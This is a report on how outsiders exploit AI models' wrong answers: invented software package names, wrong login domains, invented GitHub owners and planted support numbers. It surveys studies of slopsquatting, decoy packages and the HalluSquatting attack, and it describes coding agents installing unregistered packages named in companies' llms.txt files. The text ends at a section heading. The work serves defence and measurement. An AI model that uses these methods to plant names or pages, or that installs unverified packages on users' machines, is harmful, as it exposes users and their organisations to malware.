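# When Someone Else Exploits an AI Model's Honest Mistake: Invented Packages, Wrong Web Addresses and Fake Support Numbers

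## What a three-party harm chain is and where the pattern comes from

AI models sometimes give people a convincing name for a software package that does not exist, the wrong web address for a bank or the wrong support number for a company. Most of these mistakes waste a few minutes. A few do much more harm, because someone else controls the package name, address or number the model gave. A three-party harm chain is a harm of this kind, which requires a model's mistake, a user who acts on it and an outsider who exploits it.

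Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a short Python script. The model writes the script and puts above it the command for installing a package that the script needs. The package's name sounds plausible, but no such package existed when models first began to give it. Some weeks before the programmer's request, another person noticed the name in models' answers and published a package under it with malicious code inside. The programmer pastes the command into a terminal and the installation works, which seems to confirm the advice, but the stranger's code is now running on the programmer's computer.

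In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) describes the same sequence in six stages, as the threat that motivates a test of five recent models. The attacker does not tamper with the model, have earlier access to the programmer's machine, or contact the programmer or the company behind the model. Invented names accounted for 3.6 to 5.0% of the five models' package mentions, and after the tests somebody registered a package containing malware under one of those names. In this report, an invented name is a package, domain or repository name that a model gives although nothing real has that name.

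The attack depends on how programmers install ready-made code, which they get by name from public stores called package registries. Two of these, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, together hold millions of packages. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and Churilov notes that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. To install a package, a programmer types a one-line command, such as "pip install" followed by a name, and the installer fetches whatever is published under exactly that name. Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Beyond Typosquatting* that a wrong name installs a completely different package, and that one command can pull in hundreds of further packages.

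Web addresses have a similar weakness. A domain is the part of an address that identifies the site, and registrars, the companies that sell domains, let almost anyone register an unclaimed one. An attacker can exploit AI search answers without registering anything. A model writes these short answers from web pages a search engine has just found. The reader gets one statement, perhaps with one phone number, where an older results page would have shown ten links to compare.

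### Parties and links

The provider is the company that makes the model or runs the AI product that gave the wrong answer. The user is the person who receives the answer and acts on it. The opportunist is the outsider who exploits the mistake. To do so, the opportunist needs a host, which is a service for obtaining or publishing the name, page or number, such as a package registry, domain registrar, website or phone carrier. The host does not count among the three parties because it usually does nothing beyond its ordinary business.

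The chain has four links. The error is the model's wrong answer. Occupation is when the opportunist takes control of the thing wrongly named, or puts the false content in place. Reliance is what the user does because of the answer, such as installing a package, visiting a site or calling a number. Loss is the resulting harm, which may fall on people who never saw the answer, such as the customers of a firm whose programmer installed the package.

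The links in the chain should be kept separate because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the next. A researcher can collect thousands of invented names without finding anyone who installed a malicious package, and a registered name can sit unused for years. The opportunist also has to occupy the name before the user arrives, so a model's mistake is useful to them only if it recurs.

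### Unprompted errors and planted content

In an unprompted-error chain, the model makes a mistake without anybody's help and the opportunist exploits it afterwards. The programmer's package is an example. The opportunist's part is usually called slopsquatting, which means registering a package name that AI models invent so that people who trust the model install the package. Phantom squatting is the same practice with web domains that models invent for real brands. Models can invent a wider range of things than these two terms cover. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) found made-up domains, made-up accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and made-up plugins for the automated systems that build and test software. An outsider can claim many of these as easily as a package name.

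In a planted-content chain, the opportunist first puts false information online where search engines will find it, and the model then repeats it in a poisoned answer. *Dial F for Fraud*, by Graphika, a firm that tracks online manipulation, describes an AI-generated search summary that recommended a fake support number used to ask Apple Pay users for account details.

In one kind of chain, the model invents a package that no source supports. In the other, it relies on a bad page and passes on a planted phone number, which it may copy perfectly. Checking whether the named thing exists can catch an invented package only until somebody registers it, and it can't catch a planted number at all, because the number is real and a person answers it.

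### Misuse, prompt injection and plain error

In a three-party harm chain the user is harmed, whereas in misuse the user is the wrongdoer, for example someone who asks a model to write a phishing email. The opportunist in a harm chain may also be a customer of the same provider. Li and Gao assume that attackers are ordinary users who question the model and record its answers. But the harm comes through the answer the model gives to someone else, who asked in good faith.

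Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model acts for whoever wrote them. Li and Gao explicitly exclude it. They assume that the models are benign and uncompromised, and that attackers cannot alter the training data, slip instructions into an application or change what the victim sees. Attacks that exploit invented names are therefore clearly distinct from prompt injection. Planted content is harder to distinguish, because a scammer's page and an injected page are both text that someone put online for a model to find. One workable test is whether the text would also mislead a human reader. A page with a false support number would, but hidden text ordering the model to ignore its user would mean nothing to a person. Some pages will contain both, and classifying them is a judgement call.

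Plain error is a mistake that nobody exploits. For example, the model names a package that does not exist, the install command fails, and the programmer looks for another one. The same answer can stop being plain error overnight, with no change in the model, because someone has registered the name. But not everyone who registers such a name exploits it. Neupane and colleagues mention an npm package whose name was a near-miss for a popular one, but which contained no malicious code. Its publisher wanted to stop anyone else from taking the name. Researchers also register harmless packages or domains under wrong names as decoys, to count who comes. These cases involve an error, an occupation and perhaps even reliance, but no opportunist.

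### Older mistakes that other people exploited

Outsiders were making money from predictable mistakes long before language models. What changed over the years is who, or what, made the mistake.

In typosquatting, the user makes the mistake. A squatter registers a slight misspelling of a well-known domain and waits for people to mistype it. Spaulding, Upadhyaya and Mohaisen (2016), in *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting*, trace the term to a law journal article from about 1998. They also describe a 2003 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found more than 8,800 such domains, most of them traced to one man, John Zuccarini. Squatters earned money from advertisements, from commissions for sending visitors to shops, and from selling the names to the brands they imitated. *Estimating Visitors and Advertising Costs of Typo Domains* reports that 57% of typo domains carried Google's pay-per-click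 advertisements, so a large, legal intermediary also benefited from the traffic.

One earlier variant closely resembles the software cases. Many websites load shared code from another company's address, and if the developer mistypes that address, everyone who visits the site receives whatever the owner of the mistyped domain chooses to send. Spaulding and colleagues describe a test in which researchers registered one such misspelling and counted 163,188 unique visitors in 15 days, none of whom had mistyped anything.

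Typosquatting also spread to package registries, where it no longer relied mainly on typing errors. Neupane and colleagues gathered 1,232 documented attacks that relied on confusing one package with another. Well over half came from a single campaign that altered the hyphens and underscores in names, so the total is a poor guide to how often attackers tried each technique. But many of the 13 techniques the researchers identified rely on meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, reversing two parts of a name or adding a sensible-looking suffix. A competent person could believe such names are real, and a name invented by an AI model is persuasive for the same reason. *TypoSmart* (2025) reports that attackers have also uploaded AI models to the sharing site Hugging Face under names that mimic famous ones.

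Bitsquatting exploits a machine's mistake rather than a person's. Computer memory occasionally flips a single bit, changing a one to a zero or the reverse. If the bit belongs to a stored web address, the computer may contact the wrong domain even though the user typed the address correctly. The summary of Artem Dinaburg's conference talk *Bit-squatting* (2011) lists poor manufacturing, stray radiation and heat among the causes. Dinaburg registered 30 domains, each one bit away from a popular address, and logged 52,317 requests from 12,949 internet addresses over about eight months. Some were automatic update requests, which could not have come from a person's typing error.

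Others soon tried to profit. In *Bitsquatting*, Nikiforakis, Van Acker and colleagues (2013) looked for such domains imitating the 500 most visited websites over 270 days and found 5,366. Most showed advertisements; some abused the imitated sites' commission schemes, installed malware or pushed fake antivirus programs. About 72% could not be explained by typing errors on any of three common keyboard layouts, and registrations of these domains jumped around the time of Dinaburg's talk. Squatters evidently believed that bit flips deliver visitors, though the researchers chose not to test whether they do. One talk about one technique does not show that publicity always attracts squatters.

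The closest precedent for the AI cases is a study of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) played Alexa recordings of 60 American speakers reading 188 words, repeating each recording 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% of the queries correctly. The researchers focused on 24 words that Alexa misheard more than half the time, and mostly in the same way, such as "coal" as "call". Outside developers can publish voice applications for Alexa, called skills, which users start by saying a name. Someone who published a skill under the misheard name could therefore receive users who had clearly said the name of a different one.

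To test this, Kumar and colleagues built 27 pairs of skills and tried them with voices they had not used to find the errors. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once in 25 pairs, at rates ranging from 3% for one pair to 100% for three others. The tests ran in a developer environment that real customers could not reach. In the public store, the researchers found 381 pairs of skills with confusable names and looked more closely at eight, but had no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a name in order to squat. One reviewer complained that a skill about the rock band Phish kept telling them about fish, which looks like an accident. The study therefore establishes that the error happens, but malicious squatting remains only a possibility.

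Kumar and colleagues pointed out that their attack, unlike typosquatting, exploits an error by the speech-recognition service rather than the user. A programmer who copies a command from a chatbot is in the same position as that user. Two other details of the Alexa case also carry over to chatbots. Amazon ran both the assistant and the store that listed its skills, so the provider and the host can be the same company. And since April 2017, Alexa had let people use a skill without first enabling it on their account, which removed a chance to notice the wrong name.

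Dependency confusion came to light in February 2021, and this time the fault lay in how companies had set up their own tools. Large firms keep private packages for internal use. SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks* explains that their code specified which packages to fetch but not always where to fetch them from. When the security researcher Alex Birsan published packages on public registries under the names of private ones, the firms' systems installed them. Willison (2021) notes that one reason was a setting in Python's installer that checks both the private and the public store and takes the higher version number. Birsan's packages were an early, large-scale case of decoy registration, and did no damage beyond reporting back where they had been installed. They reached more than 35 organisations, all of which had permitted security testing.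 Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, including $40,000 from Microsoft.

Planted content grew out of search-engine poisoning, where the fault lies in how results are ranked. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues analyzed one such attack, whose operators had broken into legitimate websites and filled them with fake pages on whatever people were searching for that week. The attack covered more than 5,000 domains and drew over 81,000 visits. In the slides for their talk, John and colleagues reported that about 40% of popular searches had at least one malicious link among the top results, and that scareware, false virus warnings that sell useless software, had brought in $150 million the previous year. Victims of those attacks still chose a link from a list of results.

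### The word "slopsquatting"

Bar Lanyado of the company Lasso Security documented attacks through invented package names in 2023, according to Andrew Nesbitt, who created the open-source data service Ecosyste.ms. The attack got its name in April 2025, when Nesbitt was talking with Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, about registries' logs of requests for missing packages. These logs show what developers have tried to install. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested "slopsquatting", a play on "slop", the slang for careless AI output. Nesbitt then posted the name on the social network Mastodon.

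The term "slopsquatting" spread within days. Gooding (2025) explained it on the blog of the security firm Socket on 8 April, saying that Larson coined it and Nesbitt made it popular. On 12 April Willison (2025) posted a short definition that called it "The AI brother of typosquatting". The comparison fits the opportunist, who still registers a name and waits. It fits the user less well, because someone who installs an invented package has followed a product's advice rather than made their own typing mistake.

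## How often models give wrong package names and login addresses

The model's error is the easiest stage of these attacks to study, because researchers can observe it without any victims. They ask a model many questions, collect every package name or web address in the answers, and check which are real. Most of these studies test packages, since a registry shows within seconds whether a name exists. Fewer studies test web addresses, and their results are harder to interpret.

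### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, reports the first systematic test of the package names that models give. The researchers asked 16 models programming questions, requesting Python code from all of them and JavaScript from 14. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. For the rest, the researchers had a model turn descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks. The test produced 576,000 code samples.

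Code often doesn't show which packages a programmer must install to run it, and only 7% of the output in those samples included an install command. So the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task would require. A programmer whose code failed because a package was missing might well ask the same thing. The researchers counted a name as invented if it was absent from the complete lists of PyPI and npm packages on 10 January 2024.

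The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while the lowest rate for an open model was 13.63%. Many of the open models were small, which probably explains part of the gap.

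Earlier tests by Bar Lanyado found higher rates of invented package names, 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models. The choice of questions and the rules for counting can evidently change the rate by a factor of several, so rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar methods.

### Why repetition matters more than the rate

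A model with a low error rate can be more dangerous than one with a high rate, because an opportunist can use only invented names that recur. Over 100,000 answers, a model that invented a package in 5% of them and never repeated a name would produce 5,000 invented names, but an opportunist who registered one could reach at most one person. A model that invented a package in only 1% of its answers, but always the same one, would send 1,000 people to that name.

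Spracklen and colleagues took 500 random prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the other 18%.

The recurring errors seem to come from how models choose words. A model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability and then draws one. Many false statements arise when it draws an unlikely fragment, so limiting the draw to likely fragments should reduce them. When Spracklen and colleagues did this, however, the rate of invented packages rose slightly. The wrong name is often the model's most probable answer, so the model keeps producing it.

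The repeat test covered only Python and four models, all now old. It also reused each question word for word, whereas two programmers with the same problem will phrase it differently. A name that a model gives every time is more likely to appear in a first round of testing than one it gives rarely, so the 43% applies only to names the test caught, not to every name a model might produce.

In 2024, 81% of the invented package names were each produced by only one of the 16 models tested, even though the group included several versions from the same developers. Someone who registered a typical invented name could therefore expect to reach the users of only one model.

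### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, almost 40,000 to each, and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions. For each model, it gives the share of package mentions that are invented, which is the measure Spracklen and colleagues used. It also gives the share of all answers that contain at least one invented package, which is closer to the risk a user runs by asking one question.

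| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Answers with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by the share of package mentions that are invented and best by the share of answers that contain an invented package. The rankings differ mainly because the model refused or gave no usable code on nearly a third of the questions. Those responses contain no packages, so they lower the share of answers without affecting the share of mentions. Neither ranking is very informative, because Churilov set the model to its minimum reasoning effort to save money, and the refusals may have removed some kinds of question more than others.

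Churilov checked each name against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if all four checks failed to find it. He also counted a name as invented if its package was created after the model's answer. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) is stricter and counts any package first registered after a model's training data ends as invented, since the model cannot have learned of it.

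These checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth from the 4.62 to 6.10% of mentions reported in the earlier versions. The largest correction concerned Python packages that are installed under one name and imported under another. Programmers install an image library as Pillow, for example, but their code imports it as PIL. The earlier versions counted many correct import names as errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these made up 189 of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed. Another 51 were of packages that already existed but were missing from the older lists he had used, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The remaining 12 were unclear cases and a spelling variant.

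*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) shows a similar effect from a different counting mistake. The eight models it tested invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. The figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had wrongly counted modules that come with Python as invented packages. The 24.7% rate is close to what Spracklen and colleagues found for open models in 2024. Some of the eight models are very small, and Churilov had warned that smaller models might still perform at that level.

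The stronger models now differ less in how often they invent package names. The five 2026 models Churilov tested have rates between that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, and that year's commercial average, so even the best of them is no better than GPT-4 Turbo was. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one whose weights are public, does no worse than its commercial rivals. Churilov suggests, but did not test, that developers may have gained most of what they can from cleaning up package names in training data, and that their later training methods have become more alike.

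The 2024 and 2026 results are also less comparable than the matching questions make them seem. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking models to list packages. The questions have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the 2026 rates too low. In 2024 the models invented more JavaScript packages than Python ones, but in 2026 all five models invented Python packages at a higher rate, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points of mentions.

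### How much depends on the question

*Importing Phantoms* distinguishes natural errors, in which a model invents a package unprompted, from induced errors, in which it goes along with a user who has asked for one that does not exist. Both could lead a user to a stranger's package, but only natural errors are good evidence of what happens to people who ask ordinary questions.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that ordinary questions are fairly safe. The researchers gave six models 189 tasks from an established coding benchmark, most of which call for well-known libraries. None of the 1,134 resulting programs imported an invented package, though a few seemed to until the researchers accounted for packages whose install and import names differ. They then wrote 100 prompts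 about obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of the 600 resulting programs contained an invented import.

The results probably differ from Churilov's because a task that steers the model towards a famous library gives it little opportunity to invent a package, whereas an open question requires it to recall a suitable one. Chance does not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both studies, and Churilov found an invented package in 5.11% of its Python answers. At that rate, about ten of its 189 benchmark programs would have included one.

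*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small model that runs on a user's own machine. After a second attempt, the model still recommended a suspicious package for 0 to 10% of routine coding requests and 40 to 73% of prompts that tried to bait it into inventing one. Some categories had only five or ten handwritten prompts. About half of the suspicious packages across the study did exist on PyPI, so these rates do not measure invention alone.

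In Churilov's data, the rate also varies with the source of the question. Across the five models, invented names made up 2.28% of package mentions for older Stack Overflow questions and 3.10% for recent ones. For tasks that a model had written from package descriptions, the figures were 4.79% and 5.44%. Recent topics are harder because a model's training data contain little or nothing about packages that appeared late in its training or after it. Of all the questions in these studies, the Stack Overflow ones are closest to real use, but they are the site's most upvoted and were written for human readers. None of the studies sampled the questions programmers actually ask AI models, so the everyday rate is unknown. It could be well below 2% for common tasks and well above 5% for unusual ones.

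### Names that several models invent

All five models Churilov tested, which came from four companies, invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Most of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study were rare, but these 104, under 5% of the total, accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or about 42%. Someone who registered one of these shared names could reach users of all five models.

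Churilov's data also suggest that an invented name can recur across different questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question once, and about 935 of its answers contained an invented package, but there were only 605 distinct invented names, so some must have appeared in answers to different questions. This partly addresses a limitation of the 2024 repeat test, which never varied the wording. Churilov collected only one answer per question, so there is no similar rerun of identical questions for the 2026 models.

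Registries can block some of the shared names. In spring 2026, PyPI's security team and the security firm Socket reviewed an earlier, longer version of the list, which Churilov had reported as 127 names. PyPI's rules left 41 of the PyPI names open to registration, and Socket judged that outsiders could claim 12 of the 18 npm names, for a total of 53 out of 127. Churilov did not repeat the estimate for the corrected list.

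Churilov offers two explanations for why different companies' models make the same mistake. First, the companies train their models on much the same public text, in which tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by a nickname or by its import name. Second, models extend naming patterns too far. The web framework Ember, for instance, has modules whose names look exactly like npm package names but which exist only inside Ember's main package. Four of the 104 shared names are Ember modules, and they are harmless because only Ember's own organisation can publish under that prefix.

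If these explanations are right, no single provider caused the shared errors, and none can remove them from every model by retraining its own. The overlap between pairs of models is only loosely consistent with these explanations. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, shared 344 of 1,005 invented names, the highest overlap of any pair. Anthropic's two models had one of the lowest overlaps. Churilov could not tell whether the high overlap came from shared training data or from models developing similar naming habits independently.

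Spracklen and colleagues tested other possible origins for the 76,489 distinct Python package names their models had invented. Of these, 0.17% were names of real packages that had since disappeared, and another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages. Simple misspellings were uncommon, since 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real package and nearly half differed by six or more. The shared names of 2026 are closer to real ones, and 54 of the 104 are one character away from an existing package. The two registries hold about five million names, though, so some near-matches are bound to occur by chance.

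### Wrong login addresses

The best-known test for web addresses is Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (July 2025). Netcraft sells services that find phishing sites and get them taken down. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, wording the questions as an ordinary customer might, for example by saying they had lost their bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 distinct hostnames (full site addresses such as "login.example.com") belonging to 97 domains.

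Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or without active content, and five belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses. The 33 wrong domains make up 34% of the total, which became the headline figure.

Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, not of answers. Suppose a model answers a question about one bank ten times, giving the bank's real domain nine times and a wrong one once. Half of the distinct domains are wrong, but only one answer in ten is. Netcraft did not publish how often each domain came up, so nobody can work out the share of wrong answers from its test. That share is probably lower than 34%, since a brand's real domain is likely to come up more often than any wrong one. Yet Netcraft wrote that the model was right "two-thirds of the time" and that more than one in three users could end up on the wrong site. SC Media repeated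 the error, reporting that a third of the login links were inaccurate.

Netcraft's count of 28 inactive domains includes both unregistered domains, which anyone could have bought, and parked domains, which already had owners but no site. Fewer than 28 were therefore available for an opportunist to register. None of the 97 domains was a phishing site when Netcraft classified them.

Netcraft adds that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global brands, presumably because they appear less often in training data. It gives no figures for this, but two later studies found something similar.

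### Models that can search the web

The package tests above measured what models produce from memory. Churilov left out agents and other systems that look things up, and acknowledges that retrieval could eliminate invented names. Many people now use AI products that search before they answer, so these results may overstate the problem. But a model that searches can also find a scammer's page and pass it on. When Netcraft asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link was a fake page on Google's free website service.

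No published test appears to have repeated Netcraft's login question on 2026 models with web search. The closest is a November 2026 shopping test by the company Podqi. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands and whether the brands had regional websites. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, counts 6,795 answers. Podqi classed a site as risky if it impersonated a retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knock-offs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

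These are shares of answers, which makes them more useful than Netcraft's 34% for judging what a customer faces. An answer counted even if it only mentioned a risky shop. Of those answers, 57% recommended the shop, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% advised against it. Smaller brands did worse here as well. Comparing the two tests can't show whether models have improved since 2025, because they used different questions and Podqi counted shops that were already operating, whereas most of the wrong domains Netcraft found were empty.

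A search tool doesn't help a model give correct domains if its searches fail. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. From memory, between 54% and 82% of the domains were genuine, depending on the model. With a search tool, the range was 5% to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst because its searches timed out for most brands, and it then filled the list with plausible domains that did not exist. These rates don't show how often a model would mislead someone who wants one login page, because asking for exactly 50 domains encourages models to invent some when a brand has fewer, and the models did worst on brands with few domains. The failed searches are the more worrying result, since a user would expect a model with a search tool to base its answer on something it had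 found.

Models that search also cite pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3.0 to 13.3% of the links in such models' answers were invented, with the highest rate in a product that writes long research reports. An invented link is much less useful to an opportunist than an invented domain. If the made-up page is on a real newspaper's site, for example, only the newspaper can put anything there. The study counted whole links, so it doesn't show how many an outsider could have claimed. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, a much larger study of invented domains, covered 913 brands but used prompts built to provoke errors, so it doesn't show how often models invent domains in everyday use.

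These experiments all measure how often models give wrong answers that someone could exploit. In strong models, a few percent of package mentions are invented, and a small set of recurring names accounts for much of that. The rate for login pages is still uncertain. None of the experiments involved a person who acted on a wrong answer, so they cannot show that anyone was harmed. Spracklen and colleagues considered publishing empty packages under invented names to see who would install them, but decided that this would mislead people and undermine the registry. Churilov did not register any invented names either.

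## Whether people and AI agents act on the mistake

### The huggingface-cli decoy

Before Spracklen and colleagues ruled out decoy packages, Bar Lanyado had tried one. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, models kept writing code that included the command "pip install huggingface-cli". Hugging Face does offer a tool called huggingface-cli, but programmers get it by installing a package with a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package named huggingface-cli to PyPI and tracked its downloads.

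Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, reports more than 30,000 downloads of the decoy package in three months and calls them authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure for the same package, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. Neither account explains the difference. Even 15,000 is a lot for an empty package that nobody advertised.

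But download counts are a poor measure of how many people installed the package, because PyPI's counter goes up whenever any machine fetches the file. Mirrors, which are full copies of the registry kept by some organisations, fetch every new package, and so do security companies' scanners looking for malware. Lanyado tried to allow for this by uploading a second package under a meaningless name. No programmer would have a reason to install it, so its downloads would measure the traffic that any new upload attracts. The design was sensible, but he did not publish the second package's count, so nobody else can check how much of the 30,000 was background traffic.

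Comparing the downloads with those of a package with a meaningless name doesn't correct for automated builds. Many software teams have servers that rebuild and test a program whenever somebody changes it, and each rebuild may reinstall every package. A project that listed the wrong name and rebuilt ten times a day would download the package about 900 times in three months. Thirty-four such projects could account for all 30,000 downloads, even if only one person at each had made the mistake. The number of people is probably well above 34 and well below 30,000, but the download count isn't enough to narrow it further.

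It is also uncertain how many of them had followed a model's advice. The tool is called huggingface-cli, so a programmer who knew it could guess the wrong install command without help. Others may have copied the command from a company. Lanyado searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, one of these companies was Alibaba, whose installation instructions for a project called GraphTranslator included the wrong command. Readers who followed those instructions may never have asked a model anything.

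Nobody has established how the command got into Alibaba's instructions. Its programmers may have taken it from a model, or they may have made the same guess that the models did. Models may even have learned the wrong name from mistakes in published instructions, which would fit Churilov's suggestion that they pick up nicknames from tutorials and forums. Whatever its origin, the command would have stayed on Alibaba's page even if a provider had corrected its model.

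The decoy therefore gives good evidence that a wrong name can reach real software projects, but weak evidence of how many people rely on what a model tells them. It gives no evidence of how many people check, because it did not count programmers who saw the wrong command, looked it up and installed the right package. Without knowing how many did this, researchers cannot turn 30,000 downloads, or any other count, into a rate of misplaced trust. The decoy also used only one name, that of a popular tool. Most invented names would presumably attract far fewer downloads.

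Lanyado advises programmers to check an unfamiliar package's publication date, maintenance record and community before installing it. His own decoy was new and empty, so it would have looked suspicious to anyone who made these checks. A more diligent opportunist could copy a real project's description and code, so a familiar-looking page is weak evidence that a package is genuine. A better check is whether the tool's maker tells people to install that package, although some official instructions are wrong. In this case, Hugging Face's own instructions would have shown that the decoy was the wrong package.

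### Agents that follow a company's instructions

A coding agent is an AI product that can write code and run commands on a computer, so it can install a package itself when it needs one. Reports published in August 2026 described a decoy study that caught such agents doing this inside large companies after they read a kind of file called llms.txt.

Websites publish llms.txt files for AI models to read. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, describes them as a small map of a site that saves a model from working through every page. On software companies' sites, they often include instructions for installing the product. The security firm Pandex looked for mistakes in these instructions. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, it checked 6,214 working domains owned by big technology firms, defence contractors and members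 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. It found 8,265 llms.txt files. On about one site in 50 (120 in all), one of these files referred to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

Other accounts give different figures, but the differences are too small to affect the conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565 files and 237 outdated or mistaken references. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, counts 227 install commands in the 120 files.

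The researchers registered some of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that sent back a signal when installed. Tom's Hardware reports that the first signal came after four minutes. A scanner inspecting new uploads could have produced such a quick response, so it is weak evidence on its own. The study's most useful evidence is the packages' record of which program started the installation. According to Heaton, these records pointed to coding agents, namely Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. A signal came from a Fortune 500 company's network within an hour, and a few dozen more signals followed.

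In this study, the mistake was in the documentation, not in the model. The agents read a command on a company's website and ran it as written. TechRadar lists several ways the documentation could have gone wrong, including copying errors, packages their makers had renamed or abandoned, and text a model had invented. Only the last would begin with a model's error, and the published accounts don't divide the 120 files by cause. Most of these cases may therefore fall outside the definition of a three-party harm chain.

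These cases still bear on the reliance link because they show what an agent may do once it has a wrong name, whoever supplied it. The evidence is better than Lanyado's in one respect, because the installations took place on real companies' networks and the researchers know what kind of program carried them out. The cases also show the limits of checking a package against its maker's instructions, since a careful programmer who did that at one of the 120 sites would have found the wrong name confirmed.

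The study does not give a rate of reliance either. The few dozen responses could have come from most of the agents that read the faulty instructions or from a tiny fraction of them. The figure of one site in 50 also should not be applied to the web as a whole, because few websites publish an llms.txt file and few of those files are read. Common Crawl cites an estimate by the search-analytics firm Sistrix that fewer than 0.005% of all websites have one. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* reports a much higher share, 28%, probably because it covers sites that use the company's own analytics tools, but nearly all of those files went unread.

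A wrong command is harmless if the file is never read, so the danger is concentrated in the few files that agents open when installing something. Pandex was not the first to notice this. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one case in which somebody had already used the same trick with real malware.

### Agents that invent the name and then use it

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) examines agents that make the mistake themselves while handling two everyday requests. A user might ask a coding assistant to clone a repository, which means downloading a copy of a software project from GitHub, or ask a personal assistant to install a skill, an add-on containing instructions and often code. An attacker registers the wrong name in advance, and the agent fetches whatever is there. The researchers call this attack HalluSquatting.

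A GitHub repository's address contains the owner's account name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name and leave the assistant to fill in the owner's. The researchers first tested whether six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could supply the owner's name from memory. They asked each model 100 times about each of 15 projects, ten popular ones created in 2025 and five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018.

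The models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of answers about the older projects and, on average, 92.4% of answers about the recent ones. (The paper's abstract gives "up to 85%" for cloning, which is lower than the average in its detailed results.) In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the correct owner. Most of the recent projects appeared after the models' training data ended, which is probably why, but the models usually supplied an owner anyway.

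Most of these wrong addresses were useless to an opportunist. Many contained the name of a real but unrelated account, where only the owner can publish, and others contained an obvious placeholder. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model gave an account name that did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects. The 27% is closer to how often a third party could exploit the mistake than the 92.4%, which includes every answer that would fail to lead the user to the right project.

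As with invented packages, a wrong name is more valuable to an attacker if the model repeats it often. In 12 of the 60 combinations, a single address accounted for at least 90% of the answers. In others, the answers varied widely, with 91 different addresses in one case.

#### Whether the agent looks before it acts

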